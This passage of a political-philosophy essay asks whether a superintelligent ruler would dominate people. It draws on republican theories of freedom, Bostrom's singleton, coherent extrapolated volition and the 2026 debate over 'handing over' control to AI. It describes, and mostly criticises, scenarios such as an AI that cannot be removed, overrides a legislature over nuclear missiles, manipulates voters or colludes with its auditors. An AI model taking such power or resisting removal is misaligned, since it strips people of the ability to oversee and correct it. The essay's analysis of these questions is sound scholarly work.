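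In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes the master's power as the power to interfere with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions, but lets her speak freely at election time, has given her latitude but not liberty. Pettit is mainly concerned with choices that matter for living well in a society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. Not all interference is domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a passenger who unknowingly takes someone's favourite seat on the Metro, which interferes with that person's plans but does them no injustice.

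On this account, Ruth could be dominated without knowing it, and the dominating agent need not be human. Pettit's practical standard is the *eyeball test*, under which people have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere.

### Sparrow's argument

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said he would welcome this. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

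1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow defends the fourth step against several objections. One is that the machine might interfere only when this was good for people. Sparrow replies that a dictator who did the same would still be a dictator. Another is that the machine might ask people what they wanted and act on their answers. Sparrow replies that citizens ultimately keep a government in check through their ability to overthrow it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. A third is that designers might make the machine incapable of wanting to harm people, but Sparrow questions whether it would then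 be an agent, or truly intelligent. He adds that people could never pass the eyeball test with such a machine, because they would not be its equals.

Luck points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God, if God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Anyone persuaded by it should therefore hope that God does not exist, which many people would find hard to accept. A committed republican could reply that a perfect God would be worth the loss of freedom. But a friendly superintelligence might be worth that loss too, so a republican who gives this reply keeps Sparrow's account of freedom but gives up his conclusion.

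### Would its power be arbitrary?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several accounts of what makes power dominating. On one account, power dominates people when their interests do not limit it. By that standard, a machine that reliably served people's interests would not dominate them.

In his later work, Pettit asks instead whether people control the power. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) illustrates this with a man who is trying to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. She restricts his choices, but on his terms. If she kept the key for 24 hours because she had decided it would be good for him, she would dominate him, even though he would wait just as long for his drink.

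Pettit has allowed an exception that helps the machine's defenders. A limit inside an agent can be enough to remove its power to do something, if it disables the agent as a phobia does. Someone who cannot bear to touch snakes has no power to put one in your bed. A machine that was unable to want to hurt people might be similar, and Luck doubts that this would stop it being an agent. Most people cannot genuinely want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

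This seems to be the best reply to Sparrow, but it deals only with malice. A machine that could never want to harm Ruth would still have to decide whether to let her climb mountains. It might let her climb because it values her adventures, or stop her because it values her safety. Either policy would be benevolent, and she would have no say in which one it chose.

The people who built a superintelligence might have helped decide what it allows. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI personal assistant that won't let its user buy meat. If this is coercion, the people who chose the assistant's values are the coercers, and the assistant only carries it out. Whether it is coercion depends on the circumstances. The user could get around one assistant by going to a butcher, but not if the same values governed every butcher in the world.

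Defenders can also point out that parents, states and markets already have great power over people. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible, because removing this power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. But children grow up, while a superintelligence might keep pulling further ahead of the people it looked after. States dominate people who cannot control them, which is why Pettit wants constitutions and elections. Markets are different because they have no will. Ruth's hotel can close without anyone wanting her out of work. Pettit would still want welfare laws to help her, partly because someone desperate for a job may have to accept an employer who can dominate her.

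### Is anyone free now?

Simpson thinks Pettit's standard of freedom, non-domination, is so demanding that nobody could meet it. Suppose a slave has three kind masters. Any two of them could interfere with him together, but none could do it alone, and none wants to join forces. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree because he depends on their continuing goodwill, just as he would with one kind master. But everyone who lives among other people is in this position, since their neighbours could gang up on them. If Simpson is right, a superintelligence could not take away non-domination, because nobody has it.

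Pettit replies that a dangerous group that could form is different from one that already exists. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) had already defended the theory against Simpson. In one of Pettit's examples, the racist customers in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would support him in an attack. Drivers, by contrast, have a shared plan for avoiding collisions but none for attacking cyclists, so they don't dominate cyclists as a group. The reply works better for a nation of drivers than for three masters, who could easily agree on a plan. The objection has many supporters besides Simpson. *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen, 2023) concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to settle the question.

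Neither side of this dispute does much to support the view that people can be free under a superintelligence. A superintelligence is already a single agent, so it would not need to recruit anybody. Even if neighbours do dominate one another, power spread among many people is usually safer than power held by one agent. Suppose that each master has an independent 1 per cent chance of turning hostile in a given year. A slave with one strong master faces a 1 per cent risk, while a slave with three weak masters faces a risk of about 0.03 per cent, because at least two would have to turn hostile in the same year to do harm.

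A very reliable machine could pose a smaller risk than that. If its chance of turning hostile were one in a million, Ruth would have less to fear from it than from her neighbours. Someone who objects to domination only because it is risky should then prefer the machine. Pettit says that being under another's power is a separate ground for complaint, however unlikely the other is to use it.

Niko Kolodny, whose work is the main target of Pettit's paper, doubts that this separate complaint exists. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two others, protection from invasion and objections to social hierarchy. A reliable machine would not invade anyone's body or property without good reason. Kolodny also holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. On that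 view, rule by a machine might create no hierarchy, and in that respect it would be better than rule by a king.

Pettit answers with Nora and Torvald from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over his wife. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Torvald could end her inferiority by refusing to use or approve of that power, but Pettit thinks the law needs to change. Kolodny's view is also harder to apply to a superintelligence than to a state. A machine that greeted Ruth every morning and told her what she was allowed to do might seem much more like a superior than any government department. And if a few engineers could change its instructions, they would be her superiors in the ordinary sense.

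### A single power at the top

Even if the machine did dominate people, its benefits might be worth the loss of freedom. Luck describes a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, destroys or dominates all other intelligent life to protect its comforts. In another version, a superintelligence that can act against humanity's wishes prevents this. Luck prefers the second future and concludes that we should want to be *optimally free*, meaning as free as possible while something could still interfere for the right reasons. He is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

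The example shows that it can be good to stop people from harming others, even when they would never agree to be stopped. But it gives the machine no reason to overrule Ruth's decisions about her own life. Many of the benefits don't require a ruler, since a machine that discovered a cure could tell the doctors.

Coordination is a better reason to want a ruler. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its territory. A singleton could end arms races, which continue because no country dares to stop first. It could also prevent a race to use up the resources of space. Even if an adviser convinced every government that an arms race was foolish, they might all continue it.

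A singleton could be a machine, a world dictatorship, or a democratic world republic whose citizens decide its aims. The republic could resist every threat to its existence while its voters replaced its leaders every few years, so a single supreme power does not necessarily dominate anyone. But if the supreme power is a machine, Bostrom's definition means that nobody can remove it. He adds that a superintelligent singleton could enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people would hardly notice it, in which case Ruth might think she lived in an ordinary democracy.

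Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and he warns that all of civilisation would suffer under a bad one. When a single country is badly governed, some of its people can leave, and other countries can overtake it or set a better example. A singleton would have no neighbours, so none of this could happen. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might last for ever.

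### What people would want if they were wiser

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence take its direction from human wishes. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his *volition*, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Someone who silently handed him box A would do what he said without helping him.

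Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wishes he hated nobody. The superintelligence would work out that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the killing, and would not count it as part of his volition. This resembles Frankfurt's distinction between having a desire and wanting that desire to determine what one does.

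The machine would act where these improved wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer everyone towards one, though he was already reconsidering how fixed such rules should be. If human wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should fail visibly and safely.

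Yudkowsky also meant the process to be only a starting point. It would mainly find out what humanity wanted to replace it with, so that the programmers' first attempt would not bind people for ever. Before it began, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could stop the project but not adjust it to suit themselves. He expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough, and wrote that humanity would at no point hand its destiny to an external god.

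Whether this respects people's freedom depends largely on what Yudkowsky calls *distance*, the difficulty of explaining someone's volition to them as they are now. Telling Fred where the diamond is respects his freedom, because he can look in the box. At a long distance, people would not understand the volition attributed to them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders about the long-term behaviour of a mathematical grid. Even if enough learning would turn the hunter into the scientist, it would be odd to tell the hunter that he had always wanted to know about grids.

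Yudkowsky thinks that when one human being tries to help another, the person being helped should have the final say. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at guessing one another's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering. He relaxes this limit for a machine that could predict Fred far better. But the limit also leaves people in charge of their own lives, which matters even when the prediction is accurate. Suppose the machine correctly predicts that Ruth would prefer payroll after five years on the wards. It could tell her so and she would still be running her own life if she applied for nursing anyway. If it quietly closed the course to her, it would be replacing her decision with one she might make only after years of experience she doesn't have. Berlin worried about rulers who claimed to speak for people's "real" selves, and better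 evidence about those selves would make the claim harder to resist.

Extrapolated wishes would not give people control over the machine either. It would hold power on the basis of its own prediction of how people would vote. Yudkowsky did promise real votes later, but the machine would presumably judge when people were ready for them. He also guessed that people would be worse off if it argued with them or showed its reasoning, and wanted a machine that would "shut up and help". That would make its decisions very hard to contest. He did say that such a machine would have no moral authority and that nobody would have to agree with it. Ruth could therefore disagree with its decision, but she might still lose her place on the course.

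The proposal is much easier to defend if the machine intervenes only to stop catastrophes that nearly everyone would regret. People would still make most of their own decisions, including many bad ones.

### Three regimes compared

Ruth's negative freedom, positive freedom and non-domination would differ under three regimes. Suppose the superintelligence works out that limiting nurses to forty hours a week would save 400 patients a year, but Ruth, a nurse, wants to work fifty. If the superintelligence is a ruler that nobody can remove, it imposes the limit. If it is a ruler that voters can remove, it also imposes the limit, but nurses can challenge it in court and voters can repeal it. If it is an adviser without power, it recommends the limit to a human government, which is short of nurses and rejects it, so Ruth can work her extra hours and the 400 patients a year whom the limit would have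 saved die.

| Regime | Negative freedom | Positive freedom | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent ruler nobody can remove | High, for as long as the ruler chooses | Probably highest, because good policies always take effect | None |
| Benevolent ruler voters can remove | High, within laws that people can contest | High, apart from the cost of voters' mistakes | Possible, if people can really use their control |
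| Adviser without power | Depends on the human government | Lower when people reject good advice | The machine may not dominate anyone, but other people still might |

A benevolent ruler that nobody can remove does well on every test of freedom except non-domination, which the kindly master also fails. Someone who thinks only negative and positive freedom matter should probably choose this ruler, as long as it stays benevolent.

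A superintelligence that only advised people could still threaten their freedom. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so an adviser that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would have a ruler's power. AI systems can already out-argue champion debaters in text, though most of the effect on people's opinions fades within months. Keeping a superintelligence out of office would therefore protect people's freedom only if they could also tell when it was misleading them.

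A ruler that voters can remove offers the best balance in theory, but elections alone would not prevent domination. Pettit would also want people to have the right to leave, laws that treat similar cases alike, and ways to challenge decisions between elections. The vote would have to be binding too, because a machine that could refuse to step down would still be a master, even if it always accepted the result.

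### Voting out a ruler nobody understands

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government assume *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Politicians may know less economics than central bankers, but they can see whether prices are rising and change the central bank's powers. But a superintelligence would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it.

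Rost tests a superintelligence with limited powers of government against six conditions and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the scope of its authority and making the arrangement more resilient. Rost thinks the other two failed conditions, that it must justify its decisions in terms citizens can follow and that it must not dominate them, need new political theory. He also finds that checks which normally work independently would fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the machine.

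A small loss of judgement among voters could make elections useless even if nobody rigged them. Suppose 10,001 people vote on whether the ruler is doing a good job, and each has an independent 51 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance falls to 50 per cent, the vote is no better than tossing a coin, and at 49 per cent the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Voters who got all their information from the ruler would not judge independently, so adding more of them would help very little.

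People can sometimes judge an expert without understanding the expert's reasoning, and Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which Rost discusses, allows them to rely on a track record. Ruth can see whether her patients recover, but she can't easily see whether more would have recovered under another policy, or whether the ruler has taken a risk that will only matter in eighty years. Even an excellent record would not show that the ruler should be in charge. Rost cites David Estlund, who calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy".

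Some arrangements could help voters. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within it. If people governed some regions without the machine, Ruth could compare their hospitals with hers and move there if she preferred. Some people would also still know how to run a hospital. If nobody did, voters might not dare to remove the ruler. Other AI systems could audit the ruler, and Rost notes that weaker supervisors can already partly oversee stronger models. But auditors powerful enough to restrain a superintelligence could also join forces with it, as Simpson's masters might.

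By Pettit's test, people control a government well enough if someone who loses out from a decision has good reason to think it was just tough luck, and did not depend on anyone's hostility or indifference. Suppose the ruler turns Ruth down for promotion. If she can compare her case with other nurses' and appeal to someone who can check the decision, she may have good reason to accept it as tough luck. But if only the ruler can explain the decision, she has to take its word for it.

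## Should humanity hand over control by choice?

Voters might choose to install a ruler and give up the power to remove it, even if they couldn't check its decisions. Between October and December 2026, AI executives, researchers and bloggers argued publicly about whether humanity should do this with a superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. Some proposals in the dispute would hand over much less, and an objection to one doesn't always apply to the others.

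### Government as a service

Scott Alexander, whom *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) calls "the most prominent intellectual in Silicon Valley", defended handing over control in his essay *Against Against Handover*. He treats government as a service that people may automate, as they have automated others. Most people already see much of government this way. People who call an ambulance want it to come, and they rarely ask who drew up the rota. They would lose nothing if an AI drew up a better one. The argument is weaker for decisions about what the service is for, because being good at running ambulances and schools doesn't determine how to divide money between them.

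Alexander describes five arrangements. Their names recall familiar political roles, and an AI that filled each role would leave people with roughly these powers:

| Arrangement | Role it recalls | What humans would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | The Turkish army as guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic | Elections and ordinary government, unless the AI judged that leaders had betrayed basic principles |
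| President Claude | A head of government (Claude is Anthropic's AI model) | The legislature, the courts and perhaps the power to vote the AI out |
| Parliament of Angels | A legislature with AI members | At most, the choice of members and of their instructions |
| Night Watchman | The minimal state, which only prevents violence, theft and fraud | Everything else, including bad decisions about their own lives |
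| God | A ruler with unlimited power | Whatever the AI chose to leave them |

The guardian in the first arrangement would have more power than it seems, because it would have to interpret its own mandate. Turkey's generals forced out four governments between 1960 and 1997, each time claiming to defend the republic. An AI guardian might be wiser than the generals, but people would still have to accept its view of when the constitution was in danger.

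Teslo thinks Alexander favours the fifth arrangement, but is not certain of having understood him. In the passage Teslo quotes, Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned, he would prefer to let it decide its own course and humanity's. (An *aligned* AI reliably pursues the aims people meant it to have.) They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent.

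In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) sees the best chance of survival in a global pause on AI development, preferably lasting decades. He does not suggest handing control to the AI systems of 2026. If governments fail to agree on a pause, his fallback is for AI companies that take alignment seriously to use whatever lead they have, perhaps two months or six, to work on the problem, and then release a superintelligence they hope is aligned just before less careful rivals catch up. He calls this dangerous. It would also leave almost no time to meet his own condition for handing over control, and the staff of a few companies would decide whether they were satisfied.

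### What AI 2040 would hand over

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a much more detailed proposal. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Vice President JD Vance read that earlier scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The announcement of *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

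Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones into data centres that each side can inspect. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The governments then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

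Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, they hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. An American president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them if someone attempted a coup and ordered a launch for no reason.

Alexander's reason for the handover is that the dangers remaining by then, such as nuclear war or cheating on the agreement, come from "misaligned humans doing bad things". The agreement can't prevent these forever. A government that had hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might develop a dangerous AI after a decade or more, and better hardware would eventually let far smaller groups do the same. Governments might trust a machine with the final say even if they don't trust one another with it.

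The complaint that the plan takes power away from ordinary people has a good answer, at least for the missiles. Ruth has never had a say in whether a president launches them. An AI veto would take that power from a handful of leaders and make her safer.

The two layers would not be independent, though. Suppose an elected legislature voted to take the missiles back, and the AI judged that the vote was part of a coup. The AI would get its way because it controlled the missiles, so people would run the policy layer only as long as the AI agreed to it. Pettit counts this kind of dependence as domination. The AI systems' influence would also extend beyond weapons. Alexander thinks that if they said a safe superintelligence would take until 2100, people should give them that long. He also expects AI systems with different countries' values to settle their conflicts through economic bargaining that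 humans could not follow.

People could support most of this plan without the handover. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the plan's aim as replacing a breakneck race with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. That decade would be worth having even if humans kept control of the missiles at the end of it.

### Who would have to agree?

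Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. Teslo objects to handover even if everything goes well, because people would live comfortably in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide" and might have little left to do for one another. Teslo also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented.

A vote would only partly settle the question. If all eight billion people voted and 60 per cent said yes, 3.2 billion would come under a ruler they had rejected. Ordinary constitutions also bind people who voted against them and people born later, so disagreement alone can't make a handover illegitimate. But a permanent handover, unlike a constitution that opponents can campaign to amend, could not be undone.

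In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's freedom doesn't include selling himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that gives others a reason to respect his choices. A permanent handover would be worse in one respect, since the generation that agreed to it would also give up its descendants' freedom. A ten-year trial that people could decline to renew would avoid much of this objection if they still had the power and skills to end it.

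In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) refuses to hand over control, writing, "I do not consent." He argues that perfect alignment is impossible because no complex mind is aligned even with itself. In his view, every person and every group is a coalition of wills competing for control, so nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition (what they would want if they were wiser) for a machine to act on. Any permanent settlement between these wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Zhou concludes that nothing can be trusted with authority over all of the wills.

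This is a strong objection to the arrangement Alexander calls God, but a weaker one to a Night Watchman that stopped murders and nuclear attacks and let people go on fighting over everything else. Such a Night Watchman might produce fewer permanent losers than many human governments do. A ruler also doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. People accept imperfect judges, but they can appeal against a judge's decision, and imperfections matter more in a ruler that nobody can overrule.

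Zhou also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can now often identify him as the author of unpublished essays, or recognise him from as few as ten or twelve messages in a conversation. He is mainly interested in what this means for writers, but if one AI system governed everyone and could do the same, people could not count on being able to criticise it anonymously.

### Would anything else last?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, attacked the idea in a lecture at Harvard in October. He published a version on OpenAI's website in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's. The title refers to the industry's assumption that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That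 AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said he despised this assumption and thinks people share it because that future seems inevitable to them, whether or not they like it.

Ball's evidence is that AI has displaced people more slowly than its adherents expected. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he argued, they would have predicted far more unemployment and a much greater loss of human power. This is a fair criticism of past forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could run a company alone, because today's systems still work largely alongside people. Ball acknowledged that he might be wrong. If companies run by AI started to beat human ones, he said, many basic principles of liberalism might "have to go out the window".

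Ball wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities, and has complained that the industry lacks a positive vision of its future institutions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks nobody else has a workable one either. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. He accepts that most AI companies and their leaders don't want a handover, but says they have no better solution and hope somebody will find one in time.

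Mowshowitz gives the example of the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Trustworthy systems would have to stay far enough ahead of untrustworthy ones to keep them below the level at which they could endanger the world. This would require a limit on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz points out that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

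Competition explains much of the instability. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as "roon", observing that organisations give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because doing so has been the best predictor of success. Suppose two rival firms use equally good AI systems, but one lets its system act within an hour while the other waits a day for a manager's approval. The first can make 24 moves for every one its rival makes, so the second will be under pressure to drop the approval step.

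If every way of living with superintelligence is bad, that is a reason not to build it, so Mowshowitz's objection doesn't support handing over control. Defenders of *AI 2040* also can't fully rely on the objection, because their own plan depends on two rival powers enforcing a limit on AI for years. If they can do that, Barak has the limit he needs for as long as it lasts. Alexander answers that it wouldn't last for ever, though in *Against SURA* he also mentions possibly strengthening a pause until it could continue indefinitely. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how long governments could maintain such an agreement, which none has tried to do.

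### The Axios report and Amodei's reply

The argument reached a much wider audience on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that "top AI executives" were criticising a view she described as common at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent AI take over some of their decisions. Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions told her of a consensus among "some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. "Some employees" could mean a dozen people or most of the company.

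Most of the evidence about the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes from public remarks. In February he told The New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. His essay from the same year mentioned, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward people for. But he has said that people will often want to "stay in charge", even where AI would decide better.

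Mills also cited an Anthropic slide, which came out in a lawsuit and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He accused the report of confusing whether AI should govern society, which he called "a terrible idea", with whether it should complete particular tasks from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that his view of such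 tasks was "mixed". He thought companies might have to slow or stop some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to job losses, and might need limits on how independently AI builds its successors.

The distinction is clear for cancer drugs but less so for Amodei's other examples. An AI that designs a drug is doing a task. If it also decides which patients receive the drug first, it is choosing between people's interests, which is part of what governments do. A useful test is who sets the system's aims and whether they can take the decision back. By that standard, an AI that distributed incomes according to its own judgement would be governing, even if it held no official position. Whether an autonomous weapon was governing would depend on who chose its targets and whether they could call it off.

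Amodei's rivals had made similar statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeated slogans about human control without substantially changing what they were building. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by the report.

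All four companies sell AI that automates more and more work, so each has something to gain from this argument. OpenAI benefits if the public sees Anthropic as the company that wants machines in charge, and Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" was largely a veiled reference to a claim that often comes from OpenAI. Anthropic benefits if its rivals' principles look like marketing. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash, which gives every company a reason to reject handover whatever its leaders believe. The independent writers have interests too. Teslo, Zhou and Mowshowitz publish newsletters that can gain subscribers from controversy, and Alexander has recommended grants to groups developing the inspection technology that *AI 2040* needs.

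Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial. He argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He also cites an estimate by a single writer, Teslo, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside AI companies. Mowshowitz found that Amodei's reply matched his other public statements. Even if Williams is right about the other leaders, their remarks are better evidence about Anthropic than about Amodei's own views.

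Public statements also can't show what any of these companies would do if their AI became better than people at governing. Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which outsiders could at least test. Apollo Research, a group that studies AI risks, has proposed that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated.

### Whose free will?

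Most of the dispute is not about free will, although Mills's unnamed critics warned of a slippery slope to "forfeiting free will". If Alexander's Night Watchman took power tomorrow, Ruth would still weigh her reasons before choosing a job, and she would still be responsible if she stole a neighbour's car. Compatibilists would say she had as much free will as before, and hard determinists would say she never had any.

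People would lose collective self-government, the power to decide together on laws, wars and the pace of technology, and to change their minds later. In his reply, Amodei moved from "free will" to "legitimacy" and "self-determination" within a few sentences. Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", which nobody can have alone. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argued from the Book of Genesis that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make people "like pet Labradors", which can act on their own wishes but have no say in the rules of the house.

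People can lose either kind of freedom while keeping the other. Ruth can protect some of her autonomy by switching off her assistant, but she can't opt out of an AI government by herself. A country could also keep its elections while its voters let their assistants form all their opinions. A handover would threaten individual free will more directly if the ruler used its power to change what people wanted. The arrangement called God would allow this, but a Night Watchman would have no authority to do it.

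### Would a safe driver make a good ruler?

Supporters of handing decisions to AI often compare it to letting a car drive itself. They say that once statistics show autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, people should logically drive much less, if at all. Mills describes Amodei and others as thinking that refusing to hand over control could similarly become irrational, or even unethical, once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or stopping people from harming themselves.

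The comparison works well for driving and similar tasks. Nearly everyone in a car wants to arrive alive, and crashes are easy to count. If machines caused far fewer deaths than human drivers, a town could reasonably ban human driving, as towns already ban drunk driving, because bad drivers kill other people. The residents could also repeal the ban. Similar reasoning gives some support to an AI that blocks nuclear launches. It gives less support to an AI that stops people from taking risks that endanger only themselves, like Ruth's climbing holiday.

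Evidence about cars is also much easier to gather than evidence about rulers. Suppose human drivers cause one death for every 100 million miles. If autonomous cars were equally dangerous, they would have only about a 5 per cent chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance would be good evidence that they were safer. A fleet of 30,000 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, could cover that distance in one year.

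Suppose people want equally good evidence that an AI ruler has less than a 1 per cent chance each year of making a catastrophic mistake. There is only one world to test it on, so they would need about 300 years without a catastrophe. Ten years without one would prove little, because a ruler with a 1 per cent yearly risk would have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for that long. Trials in individual cities could show whether AI runs hospitals well, but not whether it would handle a nuclear crisis safely.

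A passenger in an autonomous car still chooses where to go. Politics is largely an argument about goals, and an AI's safety record couldn't show whether a country should spend its wealth on longer lives, larger families or exploring space. An AI could predict what each choice would cost. If it also made the choice, it would be like a car that took its passenger to the hospital for an extra shift when she had asked to visit her sister.

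### What the public thinks

Williams says that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public, but the polling that Castro cites is about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026, 57 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community, and 14 per cent said they would be comfortable with one nearby. Seventy-seven per cent worried that data centres for AI would raise electricity costs. Someone could give all three negative answers out of concern about their power bill and still accept an AI running the country.

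The results of a poll about handover itself would depend heavily on its wording. A pollster testing the plan in *AI 2040* could ask, "Should an AI system control America's nuclear weapons?" or "Should an AI system be able to stop a leader from launching nuclear weapons without good reason?" Both questions describe the power that the plan would hand over in 2040, but many people would probably say no to the first and yes to the second. Teslo's objection mostly depends on whether people could take the power back, which neither question covers.

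## Could people lose autonomy without anyone deciding it?

People can lose control of something without anyone proposing to hand it over, so there is no proposal for them to refuse. Suppose a hospital's payroll office has ten clerks. When one retires, the hospital gives the work to an AI system, which costs less and makes fewer mistakes. It does the same each time another clerk leaves. After ten years the hospital can't check a payslip or change supplier, because nobody there knows how to run a payroll. Each replacement was sensible, and no manager decided to give up control of the payroll.

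### When the algorithm knows you better

In *Homo Deus*, a talk about his book of that name, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) says that people in medieval Europe treated God as the authority on who should rule and how to live. Under humanism, that authority moved to human feelings, so voters choose governments and customers decide what makes a good car. Harari thinks authority may now pass to algorithms, once they have enough data to know people better than people know themselves.

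For this to happen, an algorithm only has to make better decisions than the average person, who makes bad mistakes about what to study and whom to marry. Harari's example is Google Maps. A driver follows her instinct to turn right, ignores the app and gets stuck in traffic. Next time she turns left, as the app suggests, and arrives on time. After enough of these trips she stops consulting her instinct, and if her phone dies she has no idea where she is.

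The driver learns within the hour whether the app was right. Ruth may trust an algorithm with her career even though she will never learn how happy she would have been as a nurse.

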